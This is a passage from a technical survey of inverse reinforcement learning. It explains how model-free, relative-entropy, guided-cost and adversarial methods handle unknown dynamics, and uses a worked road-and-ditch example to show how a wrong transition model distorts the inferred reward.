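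Lee, Choi and Oh extended the Gaussian-process approach to demonstrations of what not to do, since good demonstrations contain little information about regions with low rewards. A 2025 review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, still presents Gaussian processes as a way to represent the reward in Bayesian methods. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the gradient of deep maximum entropy, which is the difference between the expert's average reward gradient and the model's.

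Objectworld is also still in use. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses it to test a method that sorts demonstrations into groups with different rewards, without fixing the number of groups in advance. The learner again starts with the MDP and has to plan for every sample, which takes a lot of computation.

Other researchers have tried to avoid this repeated planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the expert's policy with a classifier and the Q-values by regression, then computes the reward from the two. You, Lu and colleagues returned to highway driving in *Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning*, with a deep maximum-entropy method that does not need a transition model.

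## Replacing the transition model with samples

Several maximum-entropy methods, called model-free, work without a table of transition probabilities. The learner still has to find out what actions lead to, so it uses sampled trajectories. These can come from a simulator, a robot the researchers can run, or a stored batch recorded from someone other than the expert.

### Unknown and unavailable dynamics

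Papers on model-free methods usually say that these methods handle unknown dynamics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses "unknown" to mean that the learner cannot see the transition probabilities but can query them by interacting with the environment. At the junction, such a learner does not know q, but it can send a car down the shortcut any number of times and see where it ends up.

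The dynamics are unavailable if the learner cannot run such trials and has only the expert's records. For example, a learner that infers doctors' priorities from hospital files cannot try out treatments on patients. A stored batch of other people's trips is an intermediate case, because it shows the results of the actions in the batch but not of any others. The three methods below all need samples beyond the demonstrations, so they can handle unknown dynamics but not unavailable ones.

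### How the transition probabilities cancel

To compute the feature totals that a maximum-entropy model expects, the learner needs the partition function Z(θ). If T(ζ) is the product of the transition probabilities along a path ζ, then in the 2008 model with random outcomes

Z(θ) = Σ T(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ))

Importance sampling estimates such a sum from samples of a different distribution, by dividing each term by the probability of drawing it. Suppose a car follows some sampling policy, and M(ζ) is the product of that policy's action probabilities along the path. The car then produces ζ with probability T(ζ)M(ζ), and the weight of the path is

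w(ζ) = T(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / [T(ζ) M(ζ)] = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / M(ζ)

The transition probabilities cancel in the weight w(ζ) of each sampled trajectory ζ. The average weight estimates Z(θ), and Σ w(ζ)f(ζ) / Σ w(ζ) estimates the expected features. The learner has to know the sampling policy's action probabilities but not the transition probabilities, which affect the estimates only through how often each outcome appears in the sample.

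Suppose the car chooses its road at the junction by a coin toss. In 1,000 trips it takes the safe road about 500 times, gets through the shortcut cleanly about 450 times and lands in the ditch about 50 times. The coin toss contributes the same factor to every weight, so the weights are proportional to exp(−3) for the safe road, 1 for a clean shortcut and exp(−d) for the ditch. With d = 20, the model's probability for the shortcut is 450/(450 + 500 × 0.0498), or 94.8 percent, the same wrong figure that the 2008 path formula gave with the correct q. Sampling removes the need for a table of probabilities but doesn't correct the error in the formula, so even with unlimited samples the learner infers a penalty of 0.29 instead of 20.

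Small samples add another problem. There is a 36 percent chance that none of 20 coin-toss trips ends in the ditch. In that case, the estimate of Z(θ) does not depend on d. The driver's record still contains accidents, so every gradient step makes the ditch more attractive, without limit.

Long paths make good coverage much harder. If an expert chooses the better of two actions 90 percent of the time over 20 steps, it takes its most common path on 12 percent of trips. A sampler that chooses between the two actions with equal probability at each step produces that path about once in a million attempts.

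### Relative-entropy inference

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this cancellation. They look for the distribution over paths P that minimises

Σ P(ζ) log [P(ζ)/Q(ζ)]

where Q is the distribution that a baseline policy produces in the real environment. The expected total of each feature i must also lie within a tolerance εᵢ of the demonstrated one. The tolerance allows for the fact that a few demonstrations give only a rough average. The solution is Q(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), and in the importance weights the transition probabilities inside Q cancel as before.

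The expert does not have to be optimal. Boularias and colleagues show that the return of the resulting policy differs from the expert's by at most Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|. Snoswell and colleagues later showed that the 2008 maximum-entropy model is the special case with a uniform baseline policy, if all paths have the same length. The same estimator therefore works for both models, though it may favour short demonstrations when path lengths differ.

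Boularias and colleagues mainly compared their relative-entropy learner with a maximum-entropy learner that first estimated a transition model from sampled trajectories. They used a 50 × 50 grid where moves succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Both learners had ten demonstrations of 100 steps. The researchers then planned with each inferred reward using the true transition probabilities, so a bad score could only come from the reward. The maximum-entropy learner missed the high reward at the goal, and its policy earned an average of zero per step. The relative-entropy learner found a reward similar to the expert's from ten sampled trajectories.

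They blame the failure on an inaccurate model, since trajectories that start from random cells cover the grid unevenly. This is direct evidence that an estimated model can ruin an inferred reward, but they did not report how far the estimated probabilities were from the true ones. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, the model-based learner did nearly as well as the expert. In that test, it already had a list of the possible next states and only had to estimate how often each action succeeded.

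The third test was ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Ten recorded human movements served as demonstrations, and the reward had 290 features. After 1,000 sampled trajectories, the policy search had found a policy that caught the ball every time. The team left out the model-based method because they considered the dynamics too hard to model accurately. However, they had filtered the human recordings to make them consistent with their simulator, which is itself a transition model even though its probabilities aren't written out.

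### Guided cost learning

A fixed sampling policy rarely produces good paths in a difficult task, and Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore improve the sampler as the reward takes shape. They work with a cost c, the negative of the reward, and represent it with a neural network. The learner minimises

(1/N) Σ c(ζᵢ) + log [(1/M) Σ exp(−c(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ)]

The first sum runs over N demonstrations and the second over M sampled paths, with q(ζⱼ) the probability of drawing path j. Each round has three steps:

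1. Run the current controller on the robot and record the paths.
2. Update the cost, using the demonstrations and all the samples so far.
3. Improve the controller for the new cost, with a bonus for entropy.

Step 3 does use a transition model. The learner fits a linear approximation of the dynamics to the latest samples and limits how far the controller can change before the next fit. Errors in this local model mainly make the sampler worse, so the learner needs more samples or misses good paths. They do not enter the cost objective directly. However, Gleave and Toyer point out that the objective itself is sound only for deterministic dynamics.

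Finn and colleagues taught a PR2 robot to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup, by moving its arm through the task by hand. They had first tried to write a cost for the dish task themselves, and the robot cracked a plate. For pouring, success means the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup:

| Task | Relative entropy | Guided cost learning, controller from training | Guided cost learning, new controller from the learned cost |
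|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The robot needed only about 75 to 130 sampled runs per task to learn the cost. The learned pouring cost explained behaviour near the sampled paths, but when the team used it to train a new controller for another cup position, the success rate dropped from 84.7 to 34 percent. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants the reward itself. The team notes that one can keep the controller and discard the cost, which is sensible for robotics but gives up the main reason for inferring a reward.

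In their simulated tests, giving the older methods more samples generally did not help, because all the samples came from the same distribution. With small batches, the objective frequently became unbounded until the team added the demonstrations to the samples. Some earlier methods had dropped the importance weights. On a toy task with a known answer, this gave roughly the right average path but greatly overestimated the variation around it.

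### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The weight of a whole path is a product over many steps, so its estimates vary widely from sample to sample. Fu and colleagues avoid this by comparing single choices. They train a policy π and a classifier together. The classifier sees a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the expert and not from the policy:

exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)]

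The policy's reward is the log-odds of the classifier's estimate, f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so the policy is rewarded for actions that the classifier attributes to the expert. Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the policy. If training succeeds, the policy equals the expert's, and the classifier's best estimate is one-half for every state and action. Then f(s,a) equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is the advantage of the action, Q(s,a) − V(s).

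For the driver, the advantage is log 0.731 = −0.31 for the shortcut and log 0.269 = −1.31 for the safe road. Using the advantage as a reward reproduces the driver's behaviour. But it gives log-odds of 1 for the shortcut in any weather, so it transfers no better than a copy of the policy.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a shaping term h:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

They proved that, under strong conditions, g equals the true reward up to a constant and h equals the value function up to a constant. The true reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, and training must reach the global optimum. Chains of links must also connect every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid that fails this last condition because every move goes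 to an adjacent cell. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so no link connects a white cell to a black one. Adding an action that keeps the agent in place fixes this. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks meet the condition.

The transfer experiments support the split. In random MDPs with 16 states, the state-only reward matched the true reward and led to an optimal policy under new transition probabilities. A reward that could also depend on the action did little better than random behaviour under those new probabilities. In a harder test, the learner inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, and the researchers then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. The adversarial form of guided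 cost learning scored below −43, and a directly copied policy scored −58.8.

When the environment did not change, adversarial inference scored 1,238.6 on the same robot, while the adversarial form of guided cost learning, which evaluates whole paths, scored 460.6. An imitation method that infers no reward scored 1,358.7, and the expert scored 1,537.9.

### When the simulator is wrong

In these experiments, Fu and colleagues inferred the reward in the same simulated environment that had produced the demonstrations. The samples therefore followed the correct transition probabilities, although the learner was not given them explicitly.

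Suppose instead that the simulator sends the car into the ditch on 8 percent of shortcut trips, when the true rate is 10 percent. The probabilities still cancel from the weights, and the result is the same as for a learner with 0.08 in its transition table. The relative-entropy learner's inferred penalty falls from 0.29 to 0.04. A learner that trains a causal-entropy policy in the simulator and matches the driver's choices infers a penalty of 25. Drawing more samples from this simulator reduces the noise in these estimates but doesn't correct the error caused by the wrong probability.

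A classifier that also takes the next state as input can cause another error. Even when the policy chooses exactly as the driver does, 10 percent of the driver's shortcut trips end in the ditch but only 8 percent of the policy's do. Landing in the ditch is then evidence that a trip came from the driver, so training rewards the policy for landing there.

### Random outcomes and the advantage

Even with a perfect simulator, the split into g and h can fail when outcomes are random. The advantage of an action averages over everything that may follow it, while f(s,a,s') depends only on the next state that occurred. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that f is only a single-sample estimate of the advantage in such environments.

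Both roads from the junction can lead home, so if g depends only on the state, f has a single value for the step from the junction to home. To equal the advantage, f would have to be −1.31 after the safe road and −0.31 after a clean run on the shortcut. Gleave and Toyer state generally that if two actions with different advantages can lead to the same next state, no function of the two states can equal both.

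Letting g depend on the action removes this contradiction but moves the penalty from the ditch to the shortcut. With the true reward and the true value function, f is 1.69 for a clean run on the shortcut and −18.31 for a trip into the ditch. The average is the correct −0.31, but the classifier scores each trip separately. When the policy behaves exactly like the driver, a clean run is equally likely to have come from either, yet the classifier gives the driver an 88 percent chance. Training therefore pushes f away from the true reward. A perfect fit requires the same f for both outcomes, so h must be the same at home and in the ditch. This leaves no penalty on the ditch and a penalty of 2 on the shortcut, which is the reward that kept the robot on the shortcut in the rain.

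*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* separates two difficulties. The first is a realizability gap, meaning that there may be no g and h that fit exactly. The second is an identification gap, meaning that even a learner that matches the advantage on average can determine h only if the transition probabilities also satisfy a condition called completeness. Roughly, these probabilities must vary enough across states and actions that different functions h give different averages.

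Despite this, papers still use the older path formula for random environments. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on maximum causal entropy but gives the likelihood of a path in the 2008 form, as do Fu and colleagues.

### A learned transition model inside the reward

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, respond by bringing a transition model back. Their learner estimates a model P̂ from its own interactions and replaces the value of the observed next state with an average:

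f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s)

With the correct q, the true reward gives exactly −0.31 for the shortcut whether or not the car ends up in the ditch, so training the classifier doesn't move it away from the true reward. But the shaping ambiguity remains, since R can depend on the action and many pairs of R and h give the same f. Errors in the model also affect the result again. With an estimated risk of 0.08, the true reward gives an advantage of 0.09, which can't be the logarithm of a probability because it is positive.

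Zhan and colleagues bound the damage. Let ε be the error of the model, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities). Let |S| be the number of states and R_max the largest possible reward. For every reward R that explains the expert under the true model, there is a reward R̂ that explains the expert under the estimated one, with

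max |R − R̂| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · |S| · ε · R_max

The proof keeps the value function fixed and adjusts the reward to offset the residual, as in the gravel example. With 16 states, γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1 and a model error of 0.01, the bound is 15.8. Two such rewards can't differ by more than 2, so the bound is useless here. The assumption also limits the average error over the states in the data, while the theorem's bound applies to the worst state.

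A more basic limitation is that the theorem guarantees that a nearby reward exists, but not that the learner will find it. With a risk of 0.08 at the junction, a reward with a penalty of 20 for the ditch and 0.4 for the shortcut explains the driver's behavior perfectly, and no part of that reward is off by more than 0.4. But a learner that assumes the shortcut itself has no penalty infers a penalty of 25 for the ditch, which is off by 5.

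The second theorem concerns performance. It bounds the difference between two optimal values by

ε · R_max · [γ + (1 + γ)|S|] / (1 − γ)²

The bound compares the value of the best policy for R in the true environment with the value of the best policy for R̂ in the estimated environment, as scored by R̂. It therefore does not directly limit how much true reward the learned policy loses in the true environment. Other work gives more careful guarantees for models estimated from samples.

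The experiments are more encouraging. The team added random noise to simulated robot tasks and reported the best score each method reached. With ten expert trajectories, the results were:

| Task | Expert | Adversarial inference | With a learned transition model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,786 | 2,092 | 2,408 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,567 | 464 | 889 |
| Walker2d | 3,109 | 1,171 | 2,509 |

The new method used a tenth as many steps in the environment. Part of that saving comes from training on trajectories generated by the learned model, but in a separate Hopper test the method kept most of its gain in score without them. On the Atari game BattleZone, it scored 14,400, compared with 1,200 for an adversarial method and 22,300 for the expert. Without added noise, it reached only 6,510 on HalfCheetah, where another adversarial method reached 10,102 and the expert 13,499. The team suspects that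 errors in the learned model accumulated there.

High scores on tasks like Hopper can also be weak evidence about the quality of the reward. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that an agent can appear competent at Hopper if it receives a fixed positive reward for every step until it falls over. Zhan and colleagues tested their policies in the same environment used for training, so the results do not show whether the rewards would transfer to other environments.

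In an additional experiment on noisy HalfCheetah, they varied the model's quality by setting the width of its hidden layers to values from 8 to 256 units. They trained the policy only on real trajectories, so that model errors could affect it only through the reward. Returns rose as the model's error fell, most clearly between 8 and 32 units. They measured the policy's return but not the error in the reward.

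More recent methods also try to average over next states without a known model. For example, the 2025 method based on classification uses regressions that combine the outcomes of similar choices instead of treating each outcome as certain. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, from 2026, recommends using an anchor action, whose reward the analyst fixes in advance. This identifies rewards that depend on both state and action without the adversarial split into g and h, but only for the states and actions that the expert's behaviour covers.

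## What a wrong transition model does to the inferred reward

Few of the papers that developed these methods measure how an error in the transition model changes the inferred reward. In the shortcut example, one line of algebra gives the change.

### The inferred penalty

The driver takes the shortcut 73.1 percent of the time, which means log-odds of 1. Suppose the learner matches these choices but assumes that the car ends up in the ditch with probability q̂ instead of the true q. It then looks for the penalty d̂ that satisfies 3 − q̂d̂ = 1. The true values satisfy 3 − qd = 1, so

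d̂ = d × q/q̂

A learner that assumes half the true risk (q̂ = 0.05) infers a penalty of 40, twice the true value of 20. If it instead assumes twice the true risk (q̂ = 0.2), it infers a penalty of 10.

The error in the penalty depends on the ratio of the true probability to the learner's estimate, so the same absolute error matters much more for rare outcomes. Estimating a risk of 0.5 as 0.49 inflates the penalty by 2 percent, while estimating a risk of 0.02 as 0.01 doubles it. Rare outcomes also have the fewest examples in any record. If the true risk on the shortcut is 0.02, there is a 27 percent chance of exactly one accident in 20 trips, and a learner that uses the observed frequency then sets q̂ to 0.05.

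There is also a 12 percent chance of no accident, which gives q̂ = 0. The model then predicts that the driver will take the shortcut 95.3 percent of the time whatever the penalty for the ditch, so no penalty fits the driver's behaviour. A common remedy is to add one imaginary accident and one imaginary clean run to the record. This gives q̂ = 1/22 and a penalty of 44, more than twice the true one.

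A Bayesian learner does not become less certain when its model is wrong. Take the ten choices from before, seven shortcuts and three trips on the safe road, with the same three candidate penalties:

| Penalty d | Probability of the shortcut if q̂ = 0.05 | Posterior if q̂ = 0.05 | Posterior with the correct q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.4% | 8% | 24% |
| 20 | 88.1% | 22% | 75% |
| 40 | 73.1% | 70% | 1% |

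The learner now assigns the wrong penalty almost as much probability as it assigned the right one under the correct model. The fit does not reveal the error. Averaged over the three penalties, this sequence of choices has a probability of 0.00104 under the wrong model, slightly more than the 0.00097 under the correct model. More data of the same kind increases the error. After a hundred trips in the same proportions, the learner would assign a probability of more than 99.9 percent to a penalty of 40.

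### Cancellation in place and failure on transfer

On the road where it observed the driver, a learner with q̂ = 0.05 and d̂ = 40 calculates the log-odds of the shortcut as 3 − 0.05 × 40 = 1. It therefore predicts the driver's behaviour perfectly and also picks the better road for itself. A researcher who tests the reward on that road with the same model will find an expected value difference of zero.

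As with the gravel shortcut, the errors in the risk estimate and the penalty cancel only while the learner keeps both. If a survey corrects the risk estimate to 0.1 but the learner keeps its old penalty, the learner switches to the safe road and loses 1 per trip on average.

The same problem arises when the learner applies the inferred reward in a new place. Suppose that the shortcut there has a risk of 0.3, which the learner knows, and that the safe road has a cost of 9. The true penalty is 20, so the shortcut's average cost is 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is lower than the safe road's. The learner has inferred a penalty of 40, so it calculates an average cost of 12 and takes the safe road, which adds 3 to the average cost of each trip. It also predicts that the driver would take this shortcut 4.7 percent of the time, when the actual figure is 95.3 percent.

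| Assumed risk q̂ | Inferred penalty | Predicted use of the original shortcut | Estimated cost of the new shortcut | Choice if the new safe road costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 73.1% | 12 | Safe road |
| 0.1 (correct) | 20 | 73.1% | 6 | Shortcut |
| 0.2 | 10 | 73.1% | 3 | Shortcut |

The learner in the last row chooses correctly here even though its inferred penalty is wrong. It would choose wrongly if the safe road cost between 3 and 6, as would the learner in the first row if the road cost between 6 and 12. If the road cost 15, all three would take the shortcut. An inferred reward can therefore be off by a factor of two and still lead to the right choice in a transfer test.

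The errors can also cancel on transfer if the learner misjudges the new risk by the same factor as the old one. A learner that halves every risk would estimate the new one at 0.15, and 0.15 × 40 gives the correct expected penalty of 6. The danger is greatest when the learner's model is accurate in one place and inaccurate in another.

### When the expert and the learner face different dynamics

Sometimes the learner and the expert have different dynamics from the start. For example, a self-driving car may have to learn from demonstrations on a car with different brakes and tyres. Viano and colleagues study a learner that knows its own dynamics but not the expert's. It receives the expert's state visits and looks for a reward whose causal-entropy policy would produce the same visits under its own dynamics, which thus serve as a wrong model of the expert's. The reward can depend only on the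 state, since an action that works well under one set of dynamics may work badly under another.

Their main theorem limits how much true reward the learner loses compared with one that had seen an optimal expert act under the learner's own dynamics. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities, and let D be the largest of these sums. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, the loss is at most

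γ · R_max · D / (1 − γ)²

The true reward depends only on the states, so a learner that exactly reproduces the expert's state visits gets the same return as the expert. The loss is therefore the difference between the best returns available in the two environments, and a small change in the dynamics can change the best return by only a limited amount.

The bound is useful mainly for short horizons. Viano and colleagues suggest using it to determine how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment must be. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −10 and 10, and keeping the bound on the loss below 1 requires D below 0.011. For an action with two outcomes, this means an error of about half a percentage point in each probability. With γ = 0.99, an error of one percentage point gives a bound of 198, which is close to 200, the largest possible difference between two returns.

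A small example in the paper shows where the loss comes from. From the starting state, the right action leads to a good state, worth 1 per step forever, and the wrong action leads to a bad state, worth −1 per step forever. The right action always works for the learner, but for the expert, who always chooses it, it fails 10 percent of the time and leads to the bad state. The learner can match the expert's state visits only by deliberately taking the wrong action 10 percent of the time. With γ = 0.9, it then earns 7.2 instead of the 9 it would earn by always taking the right action.

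The loss in this example grows in proportion to D, but here it is 1.8 and the bound is 18. In general, the loss in the example is 1 − γ times the bound. Viano and colleagues nonetheless call the bound tight and offer the example as support.

The imaginary opponent in their robust method, who makes the worst possible moves, takes control with probability 1 − α. Training alternates between three steps:

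1. Compute how often the learner and the opponent together visit each state.
2. Adjust the reward to bring these visits closer to the expert's.
3. Find the best policies for both players under the new reward.

At the end, the learner discards the opponent and keeps its own policy. In the example, an opponent who takes over 10 percent of the time accounts for all the expert's accidents, so the learner can always choose the right action and the loss disappears. If the opponent takes over only 5 percent of the time, the learner still takes the wrong action on about 5 percent of its own moves and loses 0.95.

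This example suits the method because the expert's accidents look exactly like the opponent's worst moves. The general guarantee is less favourable. When some policy can match the expert's visits, the robust method's bound is larger than the standard method's and grows with the opponent's strength.

The experiments support the method more strongly than the general theory does. Besides the objectworld test, Viano and colleagues used four gridworlds with the same kind of random moves. In one test, 5 percent of the learner's moves were random, while the expert's share ranged from 0 to 20 percent. The standard method's return fell roughly linearly as the expert's noise moved away from 5 percent in either direction. With an opponent that took control 5 percent of the time, the return began to fall only once the expert's noise passed 10 percent. With a 10 percent opponent, it began to fall only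 past 15 percent. The opponent therefore protects against a mismatch about as large as the share of the time it is in control. An opponent that takes control too often reduces the reward somewhat, because the learner prepares for accidents that the expert never had.

The robust method also did significantly better in a gridworld where the reward had only three features: two kinds of danger and a penalty for each step. In a continuous environment, a robust version of relative-entropy inference outperformed the original over five runs.

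The method's performance outside such tests is less clear, because the main comparison shows the best of four opponent strengths, judged by the true reward, which a real learner does not have. Viano and colleagues recommend setting the strength from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics. But a learner with such an estimate could also use it to infer the reward directly. They answer that the estimate will still contain errors, which the robust method can help with.

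These results concern the learner's policy. Viano and colleagues are pessimistic about inferring the reward itself. A learner could match the same visits in many different simulators and would generally infer a different reward in each. Without knowing the expert's dynamics, it cannot tell which reward is closest to what the expert wanted.

### What theory can guarantee about the reward

A wrong reward may not matter if the goal is only to imitate the expert, but it matters a great deal if the goal is to find out what a person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are mainly concerned with the second goal. They note that researchers have long known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong, but have done little work on how sensitive the inferred reward is to these errors. Their own analysis, spread over several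 papers, covers errors in any part of the model, including the transition probabilities.

The set-up assumes unlimited data, so the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. The expert chooses this policy using the true reward and one transition model. The learner interprets the policy using a different transition model, and may return any reward that reproduces the policy under that model. The learner's method counts as robust only if every reward it could return is close enough to the true one.

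The earliest of these papers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), defines "close enough" as having exactly the same optimal policies. It proves that, under this definition, no standard method is robust to any error in the transition model, whether the method assumes an optimal expert, uses the Bayesian softmax likelihood or uses maximum causal entropy.

The proof uses a form of reward ambiguity that appears when a reward can depend on the next state. The learner can raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another, and if the average stays the same, so does the expert's behaviour. In the shortcut example, a clean run earns 0 and the ditch −20, for an average of −2. Other pairs with the same average fit the driver just as well:

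| Reward for a clean run | Reward for the ditch | Average if the risk is 0.1 | Average if the risk is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −2 | −6 |
| 2 | −38 | −2 | −10 |
| −4 | 16 | −2 | 2 |

In the last row, the driver enjoys the ditch and dislikes getting home. The three rewards are indistinguishable when the risk is 0.1 but very different when it is 0.3. The mathematics is the same whether 0.3 is the risk in a new place or the true risk on a road that the learner has misjudged. Skalse and Abate therefore also prove that none of the standard methods can guarantee transfer to arbitrary new dynamics, even if the learner's original model was perfect.

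Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that an almost correct transition model does not guarantee even similar policies, a looser requirement than exactly the same optimal policies. The 2022 paper suggests that such a model would presumably lead to similar policies. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, after removing differences that do not affect the ranking of policies. Rewards that rank all policies the same way are at distance 0, rewards that rank them in opposite order are at distance 1, and almost all pairs are close to 0.5. They prove that if the transition model is wrong at all, a learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. In the worst case, the inferred reward may be no closer to the truth than a reward picked at random.

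The paper illustrates this with a grid whose edges wrap around. On slippery ground, an attempt to step right takes the agent right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. Suppose the expert earns 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. A second reward gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for leftward steps. On slippery ground, an attempt to step right earns an average of 1 under either reward, and both explain the same behaviour. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, an agent with the first reward keeps walking right, while an agent with the second walks left.

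Slippery and firm ground are very different, however, and the counterexamples become implausible when the learner's error is small. Suppose the learner puts the shortcut's risk at 0.099 instead of 0.1. A reward that fits the driver's behavior under this estimate but values the shortcut at −12 under the true risk would have to give a clean run 988 and the ditch a penalty of 9,012. These outcomes must differ by 10/0.001 = 10,000 because an error of 0.001 in the risk has to change the shortcut's value by 10. The required difference grows without limit as the error shrinks. A learner that assumes a clean run earns 0 would instead infer a penalty of 20.2 for the ditch, which is almost right.

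Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid their negative results, though it is difficult to ensure that the set still contains the true reward. They also note that they analyze the worst case, and that a learner with a good prior could be close to the truth with high probability. The Gaussian and Laplace priors from Bayesian inference would make a reward of 988 for getting home extremely improbable.

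Another theorem in the same paper shows that the softmax methods are also not robust to arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy, even if the transition model is perfect. Every finite sample of demonstrations produces such errors, so by this strict standard the methods fail on any real data. The theorem about transition models still matters because it rules out any general guarantee that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. But the size of the error in practice depends on which rewards the learner considers.

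The inferred reward is as sensitive to errors in the discount factor as to errors in the transition model, and the theorem for the discount factor has the same threshold of 0.5. Errors in the softmax rule's noise level are harmless by comparison because they don't change the ranking of policies.

### Choosing where to observe the expert

Observing the expert in several environments removes much of this ambiguity without restricting the reward in advance. In the shortcut example, observing dry and rainy days was enough to distinguish the penalty d from an upfront charge k. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a reward can transfer even if the demonstrations leave part of it undetermined, provided the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent.

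These results do not establish which environments to use. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose them. They consider settings where changing the environment is easy but collecting demonstrations is hard. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

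The learner has a fixed list of environments with different dynamics and the same reward. It first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward. Then it repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward it knows least about, observes the expert there, and updates its estimate.

They measure information by how strongly the expert's policy would respond to a change in the reward. At the junction, the driver's choices depend on k + qd. After many dry-weather trips, the learner knows k + 0.1d accurately, but it cannot distinguish the true values from a pair with d 10 higher and k 1 lower. Trips in the rain, with q = 0.2, would help more than trips in a flood, with q = 0.5. The flood gives d much more weight, but the driver would take the shortcut less than once in a thousand trips, so the learner would gain almost nothing from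 seeing another trip on the safe road. In the rain, the driver still takes the shortcut 26.9 percent of the time, and each trip provides about 13 times as much information as it would in the flood.

Villin and colleagues prove that the learner's largest loss in any environment on the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, once the initial cycling is over. This rate does not depend on the number of environments. For environments not on the list, the guarantee has a second term, which comes from parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal. Only a better list would reduce this term, however many demonstrations there are.

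In one experiment, they generated sets of ten environments with 20 states and 5 actions each, collected 100 demonstrations and tested the results under 1,000 new sets of dynamics. In the "uniform" sets, all pairs of environments differed about equally in what they revealed about the reward. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs were similar and others very different. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100:

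| How the learner collected and used demonstrations | Uniform sets | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after initial cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, inferring a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying the policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |

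Active choice helps most when some environments are more informative than others. In the bottom two rows, where the demonstrations come from a single environment, copying the expert's policy worked better under new dynamics than inferring a reward and planning with it. This contradicts the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning. The problems are small and randomly generated, but they show that a reward does not always transfer better than a policy.

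Villin and colleagues also tested the method on sets of 100 mazes with three possible goals. Active choice without the initial cycling needed 20 demonstrations to perform as well as cycling throughout did with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind the expert wanders at random, so the learner can infer that no reachable cell is better than any other.

In both experiments the method worked better without the initial cycling, although the proof requires it. The required length of the cycling depends on the true reward, which the learner does not know, so the team used a third of the demonstrations.

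The method requires the exact transition probabilities of every environment on the list, which it uses to compute the expert's policy for each candidate reward and to measure how informative each environment is. It also assumes that the expert knows these probabilities and acts on the same reward everywhere, with a noise level known to the learner, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. An appendix allows for experts who depart from the assumed policy, and adds an error proportional to how much they lose by doing so. The guarantees do not cover a learner with wrong transition probabilities.

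In the shortcut example, suppose the learner has the correct risk of 0.2 for rainy days but uses 0.05 instead of 0.1 for dry ones. It solves 3 − k − 0.05d = 1 and 3 − k − 0.2d = −1, and gets d = 13.3 and k = 1.33. This reward fits both kinds of weather perfectly, but the values of d and k are both wrong.

A third environment can reveal the error, because there are then more equations than unknowns. If snow raises the risk to 0.3 and the learner knows this, its inferred reward predicts that the driver will take the shortcut on 8.8 percent of snowy days. The driver does so on 4.7 percent, and with enough trips the difference becomes clear. But this check fails if the learner misjudges every risk by the same factor. If it halves all three risks, for example, d = 40 and k = 0 fit every kind of weather exactly.

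## Estimating the dynamics and the reward together

A log of trips records the driver's choices and how often cars ended up in the ditch. A two-stage learner uses those outcomes to fit a transition model before estimating the reward. Herman and colleagues estimate both at once, in a method they call simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD).

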